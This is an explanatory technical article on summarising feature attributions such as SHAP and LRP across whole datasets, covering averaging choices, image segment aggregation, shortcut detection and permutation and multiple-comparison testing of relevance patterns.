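# From Single Explanations to Whole Datasets: Averaging, Testing and Clustering Feature Attributions

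## From explaining one prediction to describing a whole dataset

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction for a particular input by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. For example, the features of a photograph are its pixels, and those of a patient's record are entries such as age and blood pressure. The set of scores for one prediction is called an attribution. Researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, combine their inputs through so many parameters that nobody can work out the reasons for a prediction by inspecting the model.

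A feature attribution explains a single prediction. Developers and auditors usually also want to know which features a model relies on in general, whether it handles some inputs differently from others, and whether part of its accuracy comes from an accident in the data. They therefore compute attributions for hundreds or thousands of inputs and summarise them. One common method is aggregation, which reduces many attributions to one summary, such as an average score per feature. The other common tools are statistical tests and clustering algorithms. Each method adds assumptions, and a summary can mislead even when every attribution behind it is sound.

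### Scores for a single prediction

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with a classifier that separates photographs with a cat from photographs without one. The classifier's output f(x) is a single number, positive for "cat" and negative for "no cat". If a very coarse photograph had only four patches and an output of 2.0, the attribution might be 1.5 for the patch with the ears, 0.7 for the body, 0.1 for the sofa and −0.3 for a dog's lead on the floor. Positive scores mark evidence for a cat, and negative scores mark evidence against one. The scores form a heatmap when drawn over the photograph in colour.

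The four scores add up to 2.0, as LRP requires. The method works back through the network's layers from the output to the input, splitting each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. The simplest version splits the score in proportion to what each of them contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x) for an input with d features. Bach and colleagues warned that this sum guarantees neither a unique attribution nor a meaningful one. They constructed a rule for a linear classifier that gives scores with the correct sum but the same sign as the output. Such a rule would make every pixel of a cat photograph, including the lead, count as evidence for the cat.

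SHAP values instead divide up the difference between f(x) and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts them from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The calculation begins with the average prediction, the best guess at the output when no features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction. Because the order usually matters, a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders. If the cat classifier's average output is −0.4, the SHAP values for the photograph above sum to 2 − (−0.4) = 2.4.

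A score thus always depends on what the method compares the input with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. They use Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the input being explained. The correct attribution is ½ for each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₁ when the reference is (1, 0). Scores also depend on the method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone pooling attributions therefore has to compute them all with the same method and reference, and the summary then depends on that method as well as on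 the model.

### A table of attributions

An analyst computes attributions for a set of inputs and then summarises them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) call this set the explanation sample in *φ-Table*. The attributions fit into a table with one row per input and one column per feature, where the entry φᵢⱼ is the score of feature j for input i. Each row is one complete explanation, and with LRP or SHAP it has a known sum. Each column contains one feature's scores across all inputs.

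Such tables get large. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used data from an American health survey of the early 1970s to train a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years of follow-up. With 14,407 people and 79 features, their table holds more than 1.1 million SHAP values.

A column in medical records, such as age, means the same thing in every row, but a column in image data is a pixel position, which can show a different part of the object in each photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show heatmaps for a network that recognises ships. The most relevant part is the wheelhouse in some images and the sails or the bow in others. In the average over the images, the most relevant region is the centre of the frame, where photographers tend to put ships.

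Three operations on the table are common in the literature. Averaging each column gives one number per feature, usually the mean of the absolute scores so that positive and negative ones do not cancel. Lundberg and colleagues showed these averages in a bar chart beside a plot with one dot per person. The dots showed that many medical measurements had a low average score but mattered a great deal for a few people with unusual values.

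Testing a column means checking whether a pattern in it is larger than chance would produce. For example, a test could check whether the pixels at the bottom edge score higher for one class than for another.

Clustering groups rows, putting inputs together when their attributions are similar. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality study this way and found groups with similar predicted risks for similar reasons. They point out that this has an advantage over clustering the raw records, because SHAP values all share the unit of the model's output, while weight and age come in different units. The best-known procedure for clustering heatmaps is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced.

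A cluster is a set of inputs returned by the clustering algorithm, and its members may not share anything meaningful. The word "group" is better kept for inputs that share a property someone can establish without the clustering, such as all photographs with a caption.

### The sample, the population and the world

Suppose that a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will be back within a month, and that an analyst computes SHAP values for 1,000 patients. The same column average could end up in any of these sentences:

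- For these 1,000 patients, the number of earlier admissions received the largest average score in this model.
- For all the patients this hospital admits, the number of earlier admissions would receive the largest average score in this model.
- Earlier admissions are the best available sign that a patient of this hospital will return.

The sentence about the 1,000 patients follows from the table by arithmetic, given the method and the reference. The sentence about all the hospital's patients is still about the model, but it requires that the 1,000 resemble the rest, and it is subject to sampling error. The sentence about earlier admissions as a sign is about patients, and the model might be wrong about them. Kim and colleagues read their own summaries in the narrowest way, as statements about a trained model over the explanation sample and not about causes or the process that generated the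 data.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) define two errors that measure the gaps between such claims. Let m̂ be the trained model, m the best possible predictor for the same task, and g a summary such as the average prediction at each value of one feature. The estimation error is the distance between g(m̂) and its estimate from a finite set of inputs. The model error is the distance between g(m̂) and g(m). Generalizing from the sample to the population introduces estimation error. Generalizing further to the world adds model error, which explaining more inputs does not reduce.

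Their worked example is a neural network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from data on Portuguese schools. They plotted the expected mathematics grade against the grade in Portuguese, once with a confidence band for estimation error alone and once with a band for both estimation error and model error. Most of the uncertainty came from the model error. The relationship was reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, but very uncertain outside that range, where data were sparse. Even the wider band depends on the untestable assumption that the learning algorithm would find the best predictor on average over many training sets. The relationship is also only an association, so it is no reason to expect that tutoring in Portuguese would raise anyone's mathematics grade.

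A feature attribution can be wrong about the model and still reasonable about the world, so a claim about the world is not simply a less certain version of a claim about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 people. They left out body mass index (BMI). They then computed SHAP values in two common variants. The interventional variant breaks the statistical link between the features already revealed and the rest, and it gave BMI a score of zero. The observational variant keeps the link, and it gave BMI some of the credit because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. The observational result is false as a description of the model but reasonable as a description of which measurements carry information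 about mortality.

Chen and colleagues then showed that each variant suits a different purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they set applicants' features to the average value one at a time, in order of their SHAP ranking. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one, as expected when the question is what the model responds to. For a cancer dataset, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of those 40. Analysts therefore need to know which variant their software computed to tell which kind of claim the table supports.

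Freiesleben and colleagues connect this to the difference between auditing a model and doing science with it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, whereas a scientist has to trust it to learn from it. A surprising column or cluster therefore looks like a fault to the auditor but a finding to the scientist. They recommend several rounds of auditing before drawing scientific conclusions, which seems right, because a model that has learned an accidental pattern in the data will also produce surprises.

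### Shortcuts, and the trouble with a few heatmaps

The accidents that auditors worry about most are called shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. The word also refers to the feature behind such a rule, which correlates with the label in the data without being a valid reason for it. For example, a caption that happens to accompany most pictures of one animal is a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching his trainer's reactions. Accuracy on a test set from the same source does not reveal the problem, because the captions are in the test set too.

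If a heatmap highlights the caption in an image, the auditor has reason to check whether the model relies on it. A few heatmaps without any such sign are much weaker evidence that the model uses no shortcuts, because most inputs may not contain the shortcut at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one shortcut, a photographer's source tag, in about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used dataset. At that rate, five randomly chosen heatmaps will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the auditor needs 14 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected picture. If the shortcut occurs in 1% of the images, the auditor needs 299.

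The auditor must also recognise the shortcut on sight. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of that dataset by hand without noticing that their neural network partly identified aeroplanes by the padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanation methods, including attribution, on models that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the training data. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially with inconspicuous artefacts such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated a dependence on an artefact that the model did not use. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare how well different methods detect unknown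 artefacts, argues that some of them may be effective. Even a perfect method, however, could expose a shortcut only on inputs that contain it.

Averaging relevance scores over a dataset can hide differences between individual predictions. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs, each showing an object above a caption, and all the relevance is positive, so the scores can be treated as shares of a total. In 80 photographs, the object gets 0.9 of the relevance and the caption gets 0.1. In the other 20, the shares are reversed. The object's average share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the caption's is 0.26. No photograph has shares within 0.15 of these averages. They give the impression that the model always relies mainly on the object and a little on the caption, when the individual scores suggest that it has two prediction strategies, meaning two ways of reaching the same decision on different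 inputs.

Other tables have the same average, such as one with 100 photographs that all have shares of exactly 0.74 and 0.26, or one with 74 photographs that have all the relevance on the object and 26 that have all of it on the caption. A statistical test on the original 100 would confirm that the caption's average share exceeds 0.1, by about five standard errors, but would not show whether all the photographs contribute to the excess or only some. Clustering the rows would easily separate the 80 from the 20, since the original table has only two distinct rows, but real tables are never this clean. Finding out whether the 20 predictions depend on the caption would still require an intervention check, which means blanking out the caption and running the model again.

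The figure of 20 in 100 describes the sample. If the photographs are a random draw from a larger archive, the share in the archive plausibly lies between 13% and 29%. No such interval applies if an assistant picked the photographs because they looked interesting.

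## What an average of many explanations measures

Attributions usually contain both positive and negative scores, and their sizes can vary a lot between inputs. To get one number per feature, an analyst has to decide how to treat the signs and how much weight to give a few very large scores. These decisions can change the ranking of the features for the same set of attributions.

### Signed, absolute and power means

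Let φᵢⱼ be the score of feature j for input i, in a table with n inputs. The signed mean adds up the column and divides by n:

Sⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢⱼ

Positive and negative scores cancel, so the signed mean is large only if the feature pushes most predictions in the same direction. The mean absolute score removes the signs first:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

A feature's mean absolute SHAP value measures how far the feature moves predictions on average, in either direction. The SHAP software ranks features by this value by default. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers in 2020, and all ten used this ranking somewhere in their work.

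The power mean adds an exponent ρ:

Mⱼ(ρ) = ((1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, the result is the mean absolute score. Larger exponents give more weight to the largest scores, and as ρ grows the result approaches the largest absolute score in the column. Exponents below 1 favour features whose scores are spread across many inputs.

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) offers a choice between two exponents. Friedman and Song study internal features of a language model, which are recurring patterns of activity, such as one that responds to text about Paris. To find the features behind a fact, they edit the fact in the model, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and score each feature by how much its activation and its influence on the answer change. A single prompt gives a noisy result, so their software can repeat the comparison with several phrasings of the fact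 and pool the scores. They call the ranking with exponent ½ "breadth" and the one with exponent 2 "peak".

Suppose that feature A scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others:

| Feature | Scores | ρ = ½ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The mean absolute score ranks them equally. A wins on breadth and B wins on peak.

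If a feature scores c on a share p of the inputs and 0 on the rest, its power mean with exponent ρ is c·p^(1/ρ). A shortcut that occurs in 1% of the images therefore needs a score of 100 on those images to tie with a feature that scores 1 on every image under the mean absolute score (ρ = 1), 10 under ρ = 2 and 10,000 under ρ = ½. This gives auditors looking for rare shortcuts a reason to use a high exponent, although it also raises the average of any feature with a single faulty attribution.

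A low exponent suits someone who wants the features that matter regardless of how the question is phrased. But features can also recur for uninteresting reasons. When Friedman and Song compared edits to 25 different facts, one feature ranked among the top 15 in 12 of them, and they suspect that it tracks the editing procedure rather than any of the facts. They released the pooling tool without evaluating it, so nobody has yet shown which exponent finds the more relevant features.

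### Why signed SHAP values average to zero

The signed mean of SHAP values is zero for every feature when the explained inputs and the background come from the same population, so it shows neither a feature's direction nor its size. The background is the set of inputs that supplies values for the features not yet revealed.

In the interventional variant, the expected prediction after revealing a set S of features is

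v_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]

where x is the input being explained and X′ is a random background input. If the features are independent, combining part of a random x with the rest of a random X′ gives just another random member of the population. The average of v_S(x) over all x is therefore the average prediction, whichever features S contains. Revealing feature j changes S but leaves this average the same, so the feature's average credit is zero at every position in every order, and so is its average SHAP value.

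In the observational variant, v_S(x) is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Its average over the population is again E[f(X)], by the law of total expectation, even if the features are correlated.

The interventional variant does not need independence either. In effect, it compares x with each background input x′ in turn. Reversing a comparison flips the sign of every feature's credit. When x and x′ come from the same population, each comparison is as likely as its reverse, so the two cancel on average. If an analyst uses the same rows for both the explanation sample and the background, every column of exact SHAP values sums to zero.

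Ranking features by SHAP values therefore requires averaging their magnitudes. The signed mean is still useful when the explained inputs are deliberately chosen to differ from the background. For example, the average SHAP values of horse pictures against a background of all pictures show which features raise the "horse" output for horses. LRP avoids this problem because its scores sum to the output itself, so their signed means sum to the average output.

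### Importance without direction

A high mean absolute score shows that a feature moves predictions a long way, but it leaves open whether larger values raise or lower them. There may be no single answer. Suppose that a model computes

f = (X₁² − 1) + 0.5·X₂

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each feature has its own term with mean zero, so the SHAP values are simply φ₁ = X₁² − 1 and φ₂ = 0.5·X₂. Their mean absolute values are

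I₁ = E|X₁² − 1| = 4e^(−1/2)/√(2π) ≈ 0.97

I₂ = 0.5·E|X₂| = 0.5·√(2/π) ≈ 0.40

X₁ is more than twice as important as X₂. The best linear approximation of the model nevertheless gives X₁ a coefficient of

E[X₁f] = E[X₁³] − E[X₁] + 0.5·E[X₁X₂] = 0

while X₂ gets 0.5. Values of 2 and −2 for X₁ both raise the output by 3, and a value of 0 lowers it by 1. A medical model might treat body temperature this way, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous. Someone who reads "temperature is the most important feature" as "hotter patients are at higher risk" has misunderstood the model.

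Kim and colleagues prove in general that the ranking by mean absolute SHAP value and the ranking by linear coefficient can disagree, as they do in the example. They propose printing a coefficient, with its standard error and p-value, next to each importance score. They also report the fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's output that the linear approximation reproduces. In the example it is 0.25/2.25, or 11%, so the coefficients describe very little of the model.

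They then tested how often the two rankings differ, using simulated data with features of known types, including linear, symmetric and interacting ones. Over 100 repetitions, the rank correlation between importance and the size of the coefficient averaged 0.46. The method always recovered the sign of the truly linear features, but 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear linear direction. Results on real datasets varied widely, from a model of power-plant output in which all the top features had a clear direction and the fidelity was 0.98, to a model of bicycle rentals in which 64% did and the fidelity was 0.40. A feature with a coefficient near zero can still have a strong curved effect, so its SHAP values still need to be plotted against its values.

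### Averages compared with individual explanations

To measure what averaging loses, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed a language model's internal features and observed the effect. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained two classifiers, called probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They then used SHAP to attribute each probe's output to the features.

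A feature's local score was its SHAP value for one sentence, and its global score was the signed mean of its SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, the researchers took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores. They switched these features off one at a time and measured how much this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They computed rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, once using only their sizes (importance) and once including their signs (direction).

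Many globally important features are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. This gives local scores an advantage, because they reflect which features are active. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with only the active features:

| Probe and features | Importance, local | Importance, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
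| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network, active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With the control in place, local scores no longer predicted importance better than global scores. For the linear probe the difference was not statistically significant, and for the neural network the global scores did better. Local scores still predicted direction better for both probes, although their correlations were weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

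The zero-mean result suggests a narrower explanation. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ, a feature's SHAP value is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the feature's average in the background. Its signed mean is wⱼ times the difference between the feature's averages over the 2,000 sentences and the 100 background sentences. Both sets came from random splits of the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling error, typically about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The sign of the difference is nearly random, so the sign of the mean is too, whatever the sign of wⱼ. The mean still tends to be larger in magnitude for features with large weights and variable activity, which would explain why the global scores kept some information about importance.

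Another result supports this reading. In a test that increased each of 116 features instead of switching it off, the direction of the effect had a correlation of 0.41 with the raw weights and −0.05 with the signed mean SHAP values. The evidence is limited, since no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple testing when the test was repeated on random subsets of 20 features. The negative correlations in the table are also consistent with this reading. All 100 sentences share one set of global scores, so signs that are wrong by chance are wrong in many sentences. A different background sample could give a different result.

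The mean absolute score avoids this cancellation but still doesn't show how a feature's influence varies across inputs. Okeson and colleagues compared it with three other summaries: the full range of scores, the "typical range" from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three. One of their models uses census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute score, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34%.

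The typical range can show whether a large range comes from a few outliers or a larger subset. In a model of mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore probably matters for many patients, while the red cell count may matter for only a handful.

Seven of the ten developers then examined one of these models, first with the standard ranking and then with all four. Five used disagreements between the rankings to find new insights or start debugging. One found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably meant missing or mistyped values. The developers also became less certain about what the model had learned, and some worried about the extra time. The study was small. Everyone also saw the standard ranking first, so some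 of the change may come from looking at the model for longer.

Computing an average separately for groups of similar inputs also helps keep it relevant to individual cases. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. The method divides each customer's messages by dialogue act, the purpose of a piece of text, such as telling a hotel which area the customer prefers. For each act, it aggregates the attributions of words and phrases and stores the highest-ranked words and phrases for the "AI" and "human" classes. For a new message, the system identifies the acts, looks up the stored lists and adds up the scores. The operator then sees which wording usually counts as a sign of AI in messages with the same purposes.

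The dialogue acts come from a separate model rather than from the attributions, so these are groups, not clusters, in the sense used here. About 70% of evaluators preferred the system's explanations to a standard display of attributions. They were judging the system's whole report, including its plain-language explanations, so this result doesn't show how much averaging by group helped.

### Making images comparable

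All these averages assume that a column means the same thing in every row. Pixel columns do not, as the ship heatmaps showed.

Medical researchers can sometimes fix this by registering scans to an atlas, a standard template of the anatomy. Software warps each brain scan to match the template and applies the same warp to the heatmap. A position in the average heatmap then corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. This works only if all the images show the same anatomy, and a tumour that displaces tissue can make the match inaccurate. Photographs of ships, taken from different angles and distances, have no such template.

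Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average over labelled segments instead. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the eyes, the mane or a watermark, wherever these appear in the picture. If segment k contains Zₖ pixels and A(x, y) is the attribution of the pixel at (x, y), the segment's score is

āₖ = (1/Zₖ) Σ A(x, y)

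with the sum running over the pixels in the segment. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so opposite signs within a segment cancel. This is deliberate, since it ranks segments with consistent evidence above those with noisy scores. But it could also hide a watermark with positive scores on the letters and negative ones in the gaps between them.

Dividing a segment's relevance by its number of pixels favours small segments with concentrated relevance. In one table, the watermark averages 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. If the watermark covered 500 pixels and the mane 5,000, the mane would still have almost four times as much relevance in total. Both measures are valid, but the average shows how concentrated the relevance is, while the total shows how much the whole segment received.

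The analyst must also decide how to treat images that lack a segment. Hinns and Martens offer "relative" aggregation, which averages only over the images that contain the segment, and "absolute" aggregation, which counts a missing segment as zero. A watermark that scores 0.5 in 20 of 100 images and is missing from the rest gets 0.5 under relative aggregation and 0.1 under absolute aggregation. Absolute aggregation therefore lowers the scores of segments that are rare or that the segmentation model often misses. Hinns and Martens warn that it can also exaggerate the agreement between attribution methods, because every method ranks the undetected segments last.

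To test whether the approach reveals a rare shortcut, the researchers trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the share of watermarked zebras in the training data and computed attributions on test pictures that all had watermarks. The watermark stood out in the rankings once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy was less sensitive, differing by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks even when 25% of the training zebras had one. However, the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of 12 segments to look for, and an auditor who does not suspect a watermark might leave it off. The segmentation model can choose segments by itself, but this test did not examine how well that works.

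Researchers can also avoid pixel positions by attributing predictions to concepts inside the network. If an internal feature responds to watermarks in any corner, its scores are comparable across pictures without segmentation. In text, words move when a sentence is rephrased, so Friedman and Song add up each internal feature's scores over all word positions before pooling them across phrasings. Concept scores can also be clustered. However, internal features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. Friedman and Song caution that a ranked list of features with readable examples can look convincing and still be wrong.

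### Differences in scale and coding

Attributions can also differ in scale from one input to the next. LRP scores add up to the output, so an image with an output of 20 tends to influence the average far more than one with an output of 2. Analysts can correct for this by normalising each row before averaging. Suppose that two features have these scores:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
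| a | 10 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| Mean score | 4 | 3 |
| Mean share of the row | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Feature 1 has the higher raw average because of the single input with large scores, but Feature 2 leads when each row's scores are converted to shares, so that every row counts equally. The raw average is suited to measuring total movement in the model's output, and the shares to finding what matters for a typical input. If the scores have mixed signs, the analyst should divide them by the sum of their absolute values, because the plain sum can be close to zero.

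Friedman and Song divide by the median score for each phrasing. Hinns and Martens reduce the need for normalisation by ranking the segments within each image and averaging the ranks, which discards the distances between scores. A weakness of all these corrections is that predictions close to the average with only tiny SHAP values count as much as the clear cases after normalisation.

The ranking also depends on how the features are coded. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income model and the SHAP explainer fixed and changed only the coding of the data. For one person, replacing exact age with 12 equal-width intervals moved age from first to fifth place. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people into one category could reduce the importance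 of race to nearly zero.

They use the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant to explain the effect. An age of 30 may be unusual in the lender's data, but "under 50" is typical, so recoding age into intervals makes the applicant's age look unremarkable. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could choose the intervals that make age look least important. These results concern explanations of individual predictions. A dataset average might change less if recoding made age more important for some people and less important for others. Merging categories would probably lower the average too, because it removes the contrast between the merged groups for everyone.

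Even a harmless recoding can change a bar chart. Many models need a category such as smoking status as two separate columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". If each column has a score of −0.2 for a non-smoker, the chart shows two features of modest importance instead of one with a score of −0.4. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all columns belonging to one feature. For a dataset average, they have to be added before absolute values are taken. If one person's scores on two columns for race are 0.3 and −0.2, the net contribution is 0.1, but adding their absolute values would give 0.5.

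## Testing whether a relevance pattern is more than chance

An average computed from 1,000 patients would differ somewhat for another 1,000. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the observed one. The usual tests are valid only for hypotheses the analyst chose before looking at the attributions. Each test also accounts for only some sources of chance.

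### Sources of variation

Calculating an attribution often introduces random error. Exact SHAP values require the model's expected output for every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, therefore uses a random sample of subsets. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. Gan, Ji and colleagues showed in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) that LIME can produce different heatmaps when run twice on the same image.

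The choice of explanation sample adds sampling error. Training adds variation too, because networks that start from different random weights can reach the same accuracy but produce different attributions. In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) estimated people's ages from brain scans and reduced this variation by combining ten separately trained networks for each type of scan.

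The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around an average attribution. The analyst draws n rows from the table at random, with replacement, and recomputes the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of inputs and from calculation errors that are independent from row to row, since these errors contribute to the differences between rows. It doesn't account for errors that all rows share, such as those from using the same 100 background inputs throughout.

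The bootstrap also does not capture how attributions vary when the model is retrained, because every resample uses attributions from the same model. This is not a problem if the claim concerns the one network a hospital uses. But a claim about what networks trained on this dataset generally rely on requires retraining, and ten networks then provide only ten observations, no matter how many patients' predictions the analyst explains.

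A test of whether a feature's mean absolute score exceeds zero is almost certain to succeed, even if the model ignores the feature. Suppose random error in the calculation gives an ignored feature scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean absolute score will be about 0.08, and explaining more inputs only narrows the confidence interval around that value. Comparing two sets of inputs is more informative.

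### A permutation test for one region

*Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* describes a typical comparison. The researchers trained a network to distinguish patients from healthy controls, computed LRP heatmaps and averaged the relevance in each region of a brain atlas. Suppose a hospital repeats this and wants to test whether one region, chosen in advance, receives more relevance in patients than in controls.

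The analyst reduces each person's heatmap to one number, the relevance in that region. The null hypothesis is that this number has the same distribution in patients and controls. If this is true, the labels "patient" and "control" are interchangeable, and shuffling them should fairly often produce a group difference as large as the observed one.

If four patients score 9, 7, 6 and 4 and four controls score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the means are 6.5 and 2.75, a difference of 3.75. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight people as patients. Only the real labelling and the one that swaps the patient who scored 4 with the control who scored 5 give a difference of at least 3.75, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A test for a difference in either direction would count two more labellings, and the p-value would be 0.057. The analyst therefore has to choose the direction before seeing the scores.

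There are about 138 billion ways to assign the group labels of twenty patients and twenty controls, so in practice software tries only a random sample of them. If b of 9,999 random shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/10,000.

The people in the test must not have been in the network's training data. A network can partly memorise its training examples. Their attributions then already depend on their labels, so shuffling the labels no longer gives a fair comparison. Hofmann and colleagues computed heatmaps only for people in independent test sets, which excluded about 140 participants. Patients and controls can also differ in age or in how much they moved in the scanner. Shuffling labels only among people of similar age prevents age differences from producing a false result.

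A test across people must count each person once, because samples from the same person are not independent. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*, which used recordings of brain activity with many samples per person, first averaged each person's heatmaps for a given mental state into one map, then averaged these maps across people. If 50 scans per person are instead treated as independent, and two scans of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error comes out about five times too small (√(1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 5), so a difference of one true standard error looks like five. Counting pixels as independent observations also makes the standard error too small, because neighbouring pixels in a scan tend to have similar relevance.

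With LRP, a region may receive more relevance in patients than in controls only because most regions do. LRP scores sum to the network's output, and a network that classifies well gives patients a higher output for "multiple sclerosis", so patients have more relevance in total. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, notes that virtually everyone's scan gets a score above zero for the disease, so controls receive some relevance too. It therefore divides a region's relevance by the average for controls. If this ratio is about 3 in every region, no region stands out. To test whether one does, the analyst can use the region's share of each person's total absolute relevance.

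In a large sample, even a small difference can have a small p-value. With 10,000 patients and 10,000 controls, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations has a p-value below 0.001, but a randomly chosen patient would have more relevance in the region than a randomly chosen control only about 51% of the time. A study should therefore report the difference and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

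Rejecting the null hypothesis supports only the conclusion that relevance in the region differs between patients and controls for this network, attribution method and reference. The disease may not affect the region, because the network may be responding to a scanner artefact there. A region that the disease damages may also receive little relevance if the network gets the same information elsewhere.

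### Testing many pixels or regions

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If an analyst tests each pixel at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about 2,500 will still come out as significant. These false positives may form convincing patches, because they tend to occur together in neighbouring pixels.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about one in a million for each pixel. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. However, an ordinary permutation test with 9,999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 10,000, so no pixel could pass this threshold.

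False-discovery-rate control allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results, without identifying which ones they are. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/m. It then accepts the k smallest as significant. If five regions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.4, four are significant without correction, three with this procedure and one with Bonferroni.

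The maximum-statistic permutation test uses shuffles to correct for the number of tests. In each shuffle, the analyst randomly reassigns whole heatmaps to the two classes, recomputes the standardised difference at every pixel and records only the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold for every pixel in the real data. Like Bonferroni, this keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%, but it also accounts for the correlation between pixels. If all pixels had identical scores, the threshold would be the same as for a single test. A few thousand shuffles are enough. Because heatmap pixels are strongly correlated, this test is usually a better choice than Bonferroni when even one false positive would be a serious problem.

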